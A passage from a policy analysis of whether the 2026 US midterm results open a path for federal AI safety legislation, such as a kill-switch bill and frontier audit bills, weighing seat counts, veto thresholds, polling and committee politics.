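Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will control the committees from January. As of 1 December, Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, will join the House. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts hearings and subpoenas about how companies test their models, which is the gap in the Kill Switch Act.

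The new Democratic majority needs at least four Republicans to reach the usual 60 votes in the Senate. If Trump vetoes a bill, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override him. A compromise he would sign is probably easier to get, and it might include goals from the White House's own legislative framework, such as protecting children.

Public opinion helps the bills' supporters less than the polls suggest. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects, and many voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. In September, 64% of Americans said in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86%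 supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. But background checks for gun buyers were about as popular in 2013, and the Senate still rejected them.

Democrats also have to settle who will write the bills. Incoming committee chairs have reportedly lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over some of their work. Similar rivalries slowed the creation of the Department of Homeland Security.

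### Whether the window has opened

The simplest reading is that no policy window opened in Congress. Lawmakers had a visible problem and a choice of proposals, but the president and the Speaker opposed acting. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, said Congress never does anything until it has a "holy heck moment", and evidently the attack was not one. On this view, advocates should expect little until an AI incident kills people or disrupts daily life.

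Another possibility is that the opportunity to pass legislation arose in July and was gone by the end of September. Legislators introduced two serious bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but the accord then gave reluctant legislators a reason to wait. If so, better preparation might have helped, such as a federal bill whose sponsors had already settled the dispute over state laws. However, interest continued after September, which counts against this explanation. In November, legislators formed the new caucus and Trahan rewrote her bill. In early December, the Associated Press found several drafts still circulating, but no agreement on which ideas would become law.

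The evidence fits a slow opening better. The attack, later break-ins, the resignation at Anthropic and the chief executives' warnings each added some pressure, and then the election changed who controls Congress. This matches DeLeo and colleagues' research on how policy windows open. Less than five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and early December, which is too short a period to count as a failure. The drug law of 1938 took about eight months and the oil spill law almost 17. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits of frontier developers, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, though she has an interest in saying so.

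A gradual opening for AI legislation could still produce no new law. Trump remains president until January 2029, and Democrats may spend their time on chips, data centres and investigations. The first real evidence will be whether a committee votes on a frontier safety bill in 2027 and whether any Republicans support it.

If the policy window is opening slowly, having a finished text on the first day mattered less than the argument for preparing in advance implies. Trahan has already used the extra months to change her position on state laws. Lieu could use the time to remove the testing exclusion before the next incident.
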